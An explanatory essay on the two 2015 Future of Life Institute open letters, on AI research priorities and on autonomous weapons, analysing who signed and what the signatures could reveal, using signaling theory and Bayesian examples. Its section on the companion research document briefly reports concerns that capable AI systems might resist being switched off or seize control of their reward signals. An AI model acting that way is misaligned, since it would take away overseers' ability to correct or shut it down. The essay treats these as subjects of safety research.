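# The 2015 open letters on AI and what their expert signatures signaled

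## The two letters of 2015 and how the signatures were gathered

In 2015 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) signed two open letters. The research-priorities letter, released on 11 January, recommended more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". The autonomous-weapons letter, released on 28 July, called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that began work in 2014 and aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organized the January letter and helped to organize the July one. It hosts both on its website. Thousands of people signed each letter, including many of the best-known AI researchers of the time.

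The January letter was signed by people who disagreed about whether to fear superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks). Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed it, though only a month earlier he had published a rebuttal of the warnings about AI from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. In a passage that appears in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared the belief that AI will start doing what it wants to the belief that a calculator will start making its own calculations. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, also signed. He has written that machines more capable than people, with goals that do not match human ones, could lead to problems that are "perhaps even species-ending",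 a remark that Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes at length. What their signatures reveal depends on the wording of the four-paragraph letter, who was asked to sign, in what setting, and what anyone counted afterwards.

### Opinion before the letters

The fear of superintelligence reached the newspapers in 2014 mostly through people outside AI research. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes the book as an exploration of the future of AI and the risks it may pose to human civilization. In October, Musk told an MIT audience that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to summoning a demon. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015), which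 collects these remarks, also recalls an opinion piece from earlier in 2014 in which Russell, the only AI researcher of its four writers, joined Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in warning against dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction.

AI risk had little standing within the field. The blog Slate Star Codex recalled that in 2007 most people would not listen until somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. Once famous outsiders had spoken up, skeptics replied that no real expert agreed with them. In May 2015 Slate Star Codex answered with a list of ten living, prestigious AI researchers who had made several strong public statements about extreme risk or an approaching leap in machine intelligence. This standard excluded anyone who worried quietly. The list was worth compiling only because so many readers doubted that such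 researchers existed.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an article hostile to the alarm about AI, described researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as "the extreme minority". Conn (2015), who worked at FLI, similarly wrote in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of the year. FLI had some reason to understate how much concern existed before its conference, but the two accounts agree despite coming from opposite sides of the argument.

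In early 2015 the AI institute at the University of Georgia emailed a survey to its students, faculty, alumni and associates and received a little over 70 answers, 11 of them from present or former faculty. Nine of the 11 said that AI would not pose an existential threat, and seven said that research into minimizing its negative effects was worthwhile, so at least five held both opinions. That combination is what makes the January list look strange. The institute's editors called their survey unscientific, and 11 people at one institute cannot represent a profession, but their answers do show that holding both opinions was ordinary.

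### The Puerto Rico meeting

The January letter came out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers kept the media out and promised that nobody's talk or remarks would be shared outside the conference without the speaker's permission. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, provided money and organizational support together with FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

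Accounts of the attendance differ slightly. Popular Science reported roughly 70 researchers and said the organizers would not provide a complete list. The Future of Life Institute gave a figure of about 80 people in its review of the year. Its participants' booklet, *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 biographies, which include machine learning professors and DeepMind's founders, but also economists, philosophers, physicists, investors, law professors and Google's general counsel.

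Superintelligence was one part of the programme, which also had three-hour sessions on the economic effects of AI, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, and on law and ethics. The Sunday afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. The speakers included Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who told Popular Science later that month that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". The letter therefore circulated among people who disagreed about how much to worry about that risk.

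Conference participants saw the letter before the public did. In a notice on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's centre at Oxford, one invited participant recorded signing a letter "circulated at the conference". The Future of Life Institute wrote that "essentially everyone had signed" by the end of the weekend. Its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts worldwide attention to the letter first among the meeting's three big results.

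These first signers were not a representative sample of AI researchers. They had accepted an invitation to a three-day meeting on the opportunities and dangers of AI, and the organizers then offered them a letter on that theme to sign. The signers included all eleven members of the scientific organizing committee, among them Russell, Selman, Tegmark and the three founders of DeepMind.

### Release and the early names

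FLI released the letter on Sunday 11 January. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on FLI's site that day, and Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* (2015) gives the same date. A companion document by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark listed research topics. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) credits the law professor Ryan Calo, who had been in San Juan, with substantial input to that document.

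The press mostly took the letter for a warning, as the Live Science headline shows. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) described a call for "greater caution in the use of artificial intelligence" and pointed out that Hawking and Musk both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told Popular Science that she was alarmed by the coverage and its almost exclusive focus on superintelligence. The coverage also affects how to interpret the signature count. People who signed in San Juan had the text in front of them before any headlines appeared. Many of the thousands who signed later must have heard of the letter through the headlines, and may have thought they were endorsing something more alarmed than what was written.

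Twelve of the prominent signers listed on the letter's page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), matter most to the later dispute about what the letter meant. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Google, and Yoshua Bengio of Montréal were leading figures in neural networks, the method behind much of the decade's progress. Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher, had earned his doctorate under Hinton. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had co-founded DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State was president of the field's main scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Selman and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft and a past president of AAAI, had chaired its 2008–09 panel on long-term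 AI futures. Moshe Vardi of Rice University edited *Communications of the ACM*, a widely read computing magazine. The other two were Russell and Etzioni.

Only half of them seem to have been in San Juan. The participants' booklet has entries for Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever, Selman, Dietterich and Russell. It has none for Horvitz, though he sat on the organizing committee, or for LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Etzioni and Vardi. Those five presumably signed remotely, but it is unclear when. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the day of release, names about twenty signers and none of those five. This is only weak evidence that they signed after the release, because CSER was just giving examples.

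A name's position on the list is also no guide to how soon the person signed. AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that the earliest signers appear in the order in which they signed. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio would then have been eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth, ahead of nearly everyone who had been at the meeting. But Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI and the letter's contact person, is listed about hundredth. The list looks much more like a ranking by standing in the field, with society presidents and laboratory heads at the top, graduate students further down and physicists near the end.

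### The July launch in Buenos Aires

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, presented the autonomous-weapons letter to the press in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's large general meetings. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) dates the announcement to 28 July. Tegmark's post about the press conference, *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), is dated the next day. Walsh dealt with journalists, while the institute hosted the letter, checked signatures and managed the list.

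Walsh had also signed the January letter, and his case shows that someone could be interested in autonomous weapons and still be calm about superintelligence. In *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, written for The Conversation that January, he disclosed that he had signed early and said he thought AI able to threaten society's future was "likely still some way off". He also announced a debate he was organizing at the upcoming AAAI conference on whether to ban fully autonomous weapons.

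Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organizations among the July signers. Stop Killer Robots (2015), the campaign for a ban, circulated the letter with a selection of 14 notable signers, including Russell, Hassabis, Hawking, Musk and the IJCAI president Francesca Rossi. That selection includes only two of the twelve researchers prominent in the January dispute, Russell and Hassabis, but it is far too short to show that the other ten did not sign.

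### The counts

| Letter | Date of the count | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities | 11 January 2015 | over 70 | CSER |
| Research-priorities | 12 January 2015 | more than 150 | The Register |
| Research-priorities | 14 January 2015 | "hundreds" | University of Washington |
| Research-priorities | winter 2015, apparently February | over 6,000 | University of Georgia |
| Research-priorities | press time of the winter 2015 issue | nearly 7,000 | *AI Magazine* reprint of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* |
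| Research-priorities | annual report for 2015 | over 8,600 | Future of Life Institute |
| Research-priorities | running total, undated | 11,251 | Future of Life Institute |
| Autonomous-weapons | 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 researchers, over 11,000 others | Tegmark |
| Autonomous-weapons | later, undated | 2,981 researchers, 17,190 others | Stop Killer Robots |
| Autonomous-weapons | running total, undated | 34,378 | Future of Life Institute |

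FLI's page for the January letter is dated 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter's release, and its page for the July letter is dated 9 February 2016, more than six months after that letter's release. FLI's page about the San Juan conference, which was held in January, has an October date too, so the dates probably record when FLI set up the pages in their present form. The page for the January letter also gives two signature totals, "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 in the counter above it. The first is evidently an old figure that nobody updated.

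The January letter received more than half of its eventual signatures within about two months of its release, while the press coverage and Musk's $10 million gift for research were still recent. The autonomous-weapons letter grew even faster. It had at least 12,700 signatures the day after it was announced, so the organizers may have started collecting them beforehand, at least among researchers, though Tegmark does not mention in his post when signing opened.

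Only the July letter has a published split between AI and robotics researchers and other endorsers. Researchers made up about 13% of signers the day after launch and about 15% (2,981 of 20,171) at a later count. If the share stayed near 15% as the total rose to 34,378, about 5,000 researchers have signed, but that is an extrapolation.

We don't know how many of the January letter's 11,251 signers worked in AI. According to the editor of *AI Magazine*, the signers described themselves as computer scientists, statisticians and engineers, and also as artists, futurists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. FLI's annual report mentions thousands of "AI researchers and scientists" without separating the two groups. The share from the July letter is a poor substitute, because a letter about autonomous weapons and a letter about research priorities could easily attract different signers.

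### How people signed, and what nobody recorded

After the San Juan weekend, the January letter was opened to the public. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* reported that "Anyone can sign the letter", and the University of Georgia's editors noted that people could do so online. The Future of Life Institute now explains that a "verified" signature is one it has taken an extra step to confirm, by contacting the signer directly or finding a public declaration. It is uncertain whether its volunteers followed that rule in 2015. Such a check would establish that a person really signed, but not whether they worked in AI or had read the companion document.

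The larger gap concerns the people who did not sign. FLI did not publish a list of the researchers it had approached for either letter, or a record of those who declined, so readers cannot calculate what share of them signed. Three thousand researchers would be an impressive number if the organizers had written to four thousand, but much less so if the appeal had reached every AI and robotics laboratory in the world. The totals also don't distinguish researchers who considered the letter and refused from those who never heard of it.

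The San Juan meeting is the only case where we can roughly estimate what share of the people shown the letter signed it, because we know who attended. Of the 77 people with biographies in the participants' booklet, 65 (about 84%) also appear among the 110 or so early signers in *AI Magazine*. That is reasonably close to FLI's "essentially everyone", and the other twelve may have signed later or been left out of the magazine's selection. One of the twelve is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), who gave one of the opening talks. Lack of concern can hardly explain his absence, since Slate Star Codex quotes him telling the meeting that human-level AIs "will not be under our control".

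## What the texts asked signers to accept

Most AI researchers in 2015 could have agreed with the whole January letter without changing their minds about anything. The July letter, however, made predictions that informed people disputed at the time, and it ended with a demand.

### The January letter, claim by claim

The letter's first claim is that there is "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily". Hardly anyone in the field could have denied it. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a well-known skeptic, told people worried about malevolent AI to relax, but in the same passage he called the field's progress "undeniable". "Steadily" was also a cautious word. When Galef announced the letter for FLI, he wrote of "rapid progress", which some skeptics might have refused to sign. Even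 "steadily" could have met resistance a few years earlier, when Horvitz and Selman reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

Signers also agreed that AI's impact on society was "likely to increase", that the potential benefits were "huge", and that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". To accept the last claim, a signer only had to be able to imagine such an end. Brooks, who is not among the prominent signers, is again the most likely dissenter. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) argued that people misjudge both AI's promise and its danger. He might have objected to "huge", though presumably not to the idea that AI's effects would grow.

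The next claim is that it is important to research how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Some people doubted this. In the small University of Georgia survey, four of the 11 faculty members did not call research into minimizing AI's negative effects worthwhile. The same part of the letter describes such work as "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself", which until then had mostly developed techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". A researcher who saw AI as a set of tools and their use as somebody else's business had good reason to object to that sentence. That claim received little attention, but it may be the most substantial in the letter, because it concerns what an AI researcher's job includes.

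The letter's sentence "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do" is much more contestable for systems cleverer than people than for ordinary software, where it sounds like a truism. At least one eminent researcher, Sutton, contested it. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides on FLI's website, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and expected such beings to be far more powerful than present-day humans. He compared making them work against their will to slavery, which he thought both wrong and likely to backfire, and complained that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He proposed sharing power with them instead. This disagreement might explain why his name is missing from the early list, though that is a guess.

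The letter closes by claiming that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". Someone who considered human-level AI too distant to study might have objected to the word "concrete". But the claim also covers near-term work, so a signer thinking only of self-driving cars could accept it.

The strongest warning in the letter is "potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "extinction" or "superintelligence". Signers did not put a probability on anything or set a date. They recommended "expanded research" without specifying how much, who should pay for it, or whether any other AI work should slow down. The only "must" in the letter applies to AI systems, not people. Signing did not commit researchers to changing their own work. The BBC headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was therefore wrong, since the signers made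 no pledge and proposed no restraint on research.

### The companion document

The Future of Life Institute's companion document has about eight pages of text in the version dated 23 January, twelve days after the release. Its long-term part takes up a little under three of those pages.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark start with economics: which jobs will be automated and in what order, whether a basic income would help, and whether GDP would still be a useful measure. They then turn to law and ethics, and suggest that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. This part also covers privacy, professional ethics and autonomous weapons.

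The computer science follows under four headings. *Verification* means proving that a system meets a formal specification, in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a correct proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. *Validity* deals with those failures. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which could keep dumping out its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Its designers should have required a clean floor. *Security* means preventing outsiders from manipulating a system, and *control* means letting people correct it once it is running.

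This part opens with a quotation from a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. So Etzioni, who compared the fear of AI to a fear of calculators, had made an argument for safety research twenty years earlier. He could support most of this document without abandoning his view of superintelligence.

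The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". It rests on a short argument:

1. Some researchers are trying to build such systems.
2. Few people would say with great confidence that their chance of success is negligible. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956.
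3. A "non-negligible" chance is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a non-negligible chance of fire justifies home insurance.

The insurance analogy is incomplete because a householder insures against a fire, whereas the probability discussed in the passage is that researchers will succeed. Suppose *p* is the chance of success, *q* the chance that success then goes badly, *r* the share of that danger that research today would remove, and *L* the loss. Research that costs *c* is worthwhile only if *p* × *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. The passage defends only *p*. Later pages give reasons to take *q* seriously but don't estimate it. The examples from physics and astronomy are also selective, because Horvitz and Selman described AI's own progress as falling short of hopes. The argument still works for most readers because of the word "modest". If *c* is small and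 *L* is very large, even someone who thinks *p*, *q* and *r* are all low can agree.

The topics are bolder than this cautious introduction. The paper points out that a system choosing the best actions for completing a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and it recommends research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist. It also discusses learning systems that seize control of their own reward signals, "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave, and the difficulty of "aligning" the values of powerful systems with ours. It repeatedly cites Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a post called *Research priorities for artificial intelligence* noted the MIRI citations with approval.

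"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses superintelligence last, relying mostly on what other people had said. It quotes the report of the 2008–09 AAAI panel, which recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and also "a shared sense that additional research would be valuable". An ellipsis marks a cut between the two remarks. In the omitted text, Horvitz and Selman reported skepticism about a "coming singularity" and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Just after the quoted passage, they added that the group wanted to tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. The quotation still conveys skepticism, but the cut removed the panel's doubts about loss of control from a section about keeping control.

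The January letter names the panel as a forerunner. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, at least eight of whom signed the letter: Horvitz, Selman, Etzioni, Dietterich, Margaret Boden, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. A researcher could sign the letter without giving up any opinion in the 2009 report, but some had changed their minds anyway. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action", and reported that five years later the mood had shifted among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. The second quotation in the section on superintelligence is also from Horvitz, who wrote in 2014 that a Stanford study should ask whether "dystopic outcomes" were possible and what research could address them.

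### Whether signers endorsed the companion document

The organizers tended to assume that people who signed the letter also supported the research priorities document. The LessWrong post told readers they could sign the letter to show support for the document. When the document appeared in *AI Magazine* at the end of 2015, the Future of Life Institute's journal version stated that people had signed the letter "in support of the research priorities outlined here".

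The letter did not ask signers to endorse everything in the accompanying research document. Signers agreed that the document "gives many examples" of useful research, and a reader who thought the whole long-term part was a waste of time could still have found many examples in the rest. The document also changed after January. The journal version rejects the charge that its agenda is "anti-AI" and calls it "the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial". Neither statement is in the January version, so the early signers cannot have endorsed them.

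A few signers had a closer connection to the research priorities paper. Russell co-wrote it, and its acknowledgements thank Dietterich, Hassabis, Horvitz and Selman, among others, for feedback. Giving feedback doesn't imply agreement, but these four had at least engaged with the contents. The acknowledgements do not name LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Etzioni or Vardi. Their signatures, like those of thousands of less famous signers, show only that they thought some research of this general kind was worth doing.

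### The July letter

The January letter does not mention weapons, and its companion document contains only questions about them: whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law and, if they should be banned, whether autonomy can be defined precisely and whether anyone could enforce the ban. Six months later, the signers of the July letter demanded a ban without answering the questions about definition and enforcement. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) described the July letter as a more forceful statement of concerns that the January letter had already aired. Its tone was certainly more forceful, but it also made a demand that the January texts had not.

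Signers also accepted several predictions. According to the Future of Life Institute's letter, deploying autonomous weapons will be feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades", and if any major military power pushes ahead, an arms race is "virtually inevitable". The letter predicts that because the weapons need no rare materials, they will become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and will reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. It briefly acknowledges that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owns them, then turns to the arms race as "the key question". Opponents of a ban thought it moved on too quickly. Evan Ackerman of *IEEE Spectrum*, whose argument Gizmodo reported in order to rebut it, held that nobody could prevent such weapons and that the real question was whether armed robots would cause fewer casualties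 on both sides than armed humans.

The most detailed criticism came from two French computer scientists and an American philosopher, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), who doubted in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* that the weapons were feasible so soon. They argued that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, no machine will learn to do so from the same photographs. This is a good reason to doubt that autonomous weapons could soon obey the laws of war, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone could build them. The letter's drafters had written "practically if not legally" and were worried about users who would ignore those laws. The objection does count against the letter's remark that the weapons are "ideal" for killing members of a particular ethnic group, because the machine would have to recognize them.

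Ganascia and colleagues also saw a tension between two of the predictions. If only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, poor countries and terrorists should not be able to get them quickly. But they conceded that some weapons might be expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Toby Walsh went further in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation, writing that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was "practically on the shelves of hardware stores today".

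The letter claims that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons", just as most chemists have no interest in building chemical ones. Ganascia and colleagues replied that German and French chemists had developed many of the gases used in the First World War, and that the ban came from public horror and not from scientists. This history undermines the suggestion that a profession's distaste keeps weapons from being built, though it does not refute a claim about what chemists want now. The drafters offered no evidence about AI researchers' views. Signers could vouch for their own lack of interest but hardly for other researchers', which surveys later measured.

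### How much the ban left open

The signers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" excludes many weapons. Chansoria (2015) pointed out that the ban would not cover the US Navy's Phalanx, a computer-controlled gun in use since 1980, because it counts as defensive. Walsh confirmed this in The Conversation: "We have nothing against defensive weapons." A researcher who refused to sign noted in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, also in The Conversation, that this was narrower than what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been demanding. The researcher suspected that the reason was political, since NATO members, Israel, Japan and others had spent billions on defensive systems and would never agree to give them up.

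It is also unclear whether the distinction would work in practice. *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, a University of Oxford commentary, argued that it would not, because a country attacked by a swarm of drones would need its own swarm to defend itself.

"Meaningful human control" is just as open to interpretation. In January, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had listed its definition as an open research question. It could mean that a person must approve every shot, or only that someone watches and can intervene. The letter's definition of an autonomous weapon makes it hard to tell whether a supervised weapon counts. According to Ganascia and colleagues, the drafters shortened it from a 2012 Pentagon directive. The full version covers weapons that need no *further* human intervention once activated, and explicitly includes those that a human supervisor can override.

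The letter does not state who should enact the ban. The Conversation's *Open letter* reported that the signers were urging the United Nations to support one, and GBH reported that they wanted an international treaty. Both readings are sensible, since the letter praises earlier treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but it does not mention the UN or any government. Either way, the obligation would fall on states. Signers did not promise to refuse military funding or stay out of weapons research. The letter even approves of some military work, on the grounds that there are "many ways in which AI can make battlefields safer for humans".

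The researcher who refused to sign thought the letter effectively told AI researchers to retreat from autonomous weapons altogether. It does warn that building such weapons would "tarnish" the field. The critic replied that AI had had military uses from the start, in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and that researchers ought to work on making armed robots behave more ethically. That is a fair response to the letter's attitude, but expressing disapproval of colleagues who build weapons did not commit the signers to avoiding such work themselves.

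### The case for and against broad wording

Selman's slides help explain why the first letter asked for little and the second for much more. He wrote that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". He thought they could agree on banning autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder. Many signers would have rejected the January letter if it had given a probability of catastrophe or proposed a limit on research. Tegmark was looking for common ground, and he found enough that both Etzioni and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, signed.

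Broad wording also made it easier to raise the subject. One commenter under the LessWrong post was impressed that FLI got LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, and remembered asking Bengio about the ethics of machine learning at a conference in 2014. Bengio responded by asking whether the commenter was a reporter. This is only one anecdote from an internet forum, but it suggests that the question was unusual.

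The July letter started an argument among people who knew the field. Vardi, in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, introduced a debate on the ban in *Communications of the ACM* and wrote that, as far as he knew, computing researchers were grappling in public with an issue of such weight for the first time, which he called "a very positive development". The organizers seem to have welcomed opposition. When a former US Army officer called their proposal "unrealistic and dangerous", Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, thanked him for publishing his criticisms and announced a reply written with Russell and Walsh.

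Vardi was unhappy with the July letter's wording and considered the idea of autonomy "intrinsically vague". He observed that the killer robot in the film *The Terminator* doesn't choose its victim, because a distant defense network does. Under the letter's definition, then, that robot might not be an autonomous weapon. Ganascia and colleagues argued more broadly that scientists who speak in public as a community should make sure their science fully supports the message, and that the letter could not represent all AI and robotics researchers when some had openly disagreed with it. They also thought that tensions within the text suggested negotiation among its drafters.

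The vagueness did more harm in July than in January. Signers of the January letter could disagree about superintelligence and still all want more research, but signers of the July letter could disagree about the demand itself. Walsh wrote that a Samsung sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea had an automatic mode that could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. One signer might want that gun banned, while another might regard it as a defensive weapon that the letter does not cover.

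## How much a signature can reveal about belief

Oren Etzioni, who dismissed the fear of superintelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, both signed the January letter. Their signatures alone could not show which of them was worried. Economists and sociologists have studied the same problem in hiring, riots and revolutions since the 1970s, and their models help show what each letter's signatures could reveal.

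### Signals that cost something

The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them. Poor workers are worth 1 to the employer and good workers 2. Everyone can get education, but *y* units cost a poor worker *y* and a good worker only *y*/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker stays out of school if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. A good worker goes to school if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If the requirement is only 0.5, a poor worker gains by meeting it too (2 − 0.5 = 1.5, against 1 without it), and the employer learns nothing from the diploma. If the requirement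 is 3, nobody meets it.

A costly signal is an act that reveals belief because its drawbacks outweigh its rewards for people who lack the belief, but not for people who hold it. The January letter did not mention superintelligence, so a researcher who considered it a fantasy could sign almost as comfortably as one who feared it.

Spence also noted that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job but not for others. Signatures have the same limitation. Someone who opposed a ban on autonomous weapons would have had to endorse a demand they rejected to sign the July letter, so a signature is fairly good evidence of support for some kind of ban, but hardly any evidence of what the signer believed about superintelligence.

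### Cheap talk

Signing took a few seconds and no money, so a signature was a form of cheap talk, meaning a statement with no direct downside for the speaker, whether or not it is sincere. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company that must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even if she lacks it, and the company learns nothing.

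*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication when the speaker's and listener's interests overlap only partly. The listener expects some exaggeration, so precise statements are not credible, but vague ones can be. In equilibrium, the speaker in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range contains the real one. According to Farrell and Rabin, the further apart the interests are, the vaguer the speaker's statements must be. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs errors in the 1982 proof, but the theorem itself is correct.

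Researchers could only sign the January letter or not sign it, so a signature couldn't show how worried they were. People who wanted a little more work on software verification gave the same signal as people who feared human extinction. Both also had a reason to sign that was unrelated to their private worries if they wanted the public to see AI researchers as responsible. That reason applied whatever they believed about superintelligence, so a signature was weak evidence of that belief.

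The signatures still carry some information. Farrell and Rabin concede that treating talk as noise is always logically consistent, but they call it absurd among people who share a language. Listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. By that standard, a January signature is decent evidence that the signer agreed with what the letter literally said. A researcher who thought the work it called for was a waste of time could have ignored the letter.

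### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much evidence should change a probability. The odds that someone holds a belief, given that they signed, equal the odds before the signature multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a person is to sign if they hold the belief than if they do not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers (10%) are seriously worried about superintelligence, and all 1,000 are asked to sign either a mild letter or a demanding one about it.

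| | Mild letter | Demanding letter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the worried who would sign | 90% | 50% |
| Share of the rest who would sign | 60% | 5% |
| Worried signers | 90 | 50 |
| Other signers | 540 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 10 |
| Chance that a signer is worried | 14% | 53% |
| Chance that a non-signer is worried | 3% | 6% |

The mild letter attracts more than six times as many signatures as the demanding one, but signing it raises the chance that a signer is worried from 10% to only about 14%. Signing the demanding letter raises that chance to about 53%. An organizer who wants a long list therefore has good reason to choose the mild wording, even though it reveals less about each signer.

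As the bottom row of the table shows, refusing the mild letter is stronger evidence that someone is *not* worried than refusing the demanding one, because nearly everyone who is worried would sign the mild one. Refusals might therefore have been the most informative thing about the January letter if FLI had published them.

How much a signature reveals also depends heavily on which belief is in question. Suppose that 700 of the same 1,000 researchers think some research on AI's pitfalls is worthwhile, and that they account for 600 of the mild letter's 630 signatures. Knowing that a researcher signed then raises the chance that they hold this weaker belief from 70% to 95%. Signing the mild letter is good evidence that a researcher agrees with it, but poor evidence that they believe anything stronger.

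The weakest assumption in the table is that 60% of unworried experts would sign the mild January letter. If only 20% would, a signature would raise the chance that the signer is worried to 33%. The letter's wording makes a high figure plausible, but nobody has measured the actual share.

### Why a thousand names are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Many people read the lists to find out whether the danger was real, and cared less about what any one signer believed. They were treating the signatures as expert testimony. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used Bayes' rule to show when the agreement of more experts does not add to the evidence for a claim.

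His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. The same is true of someone who adopts a leader's opinion only 40% of the time, but does so just as often when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. A second person's agreement adds evidence for an opinion only if that person is more likely to agree when the opinion is true than when it is false.

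Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher is 1.5 times as likely to sign a warning if the danger is real, and that a reader starts by giving the danger a 10% chance. Ten researchers who sign independently multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, which raises the chance to roughly 86%. If nine of them sign only because the first one did, the ten signatures multiply the odds by 1.5 only once and the chance rises to 14%, even though the list of names looks the same.

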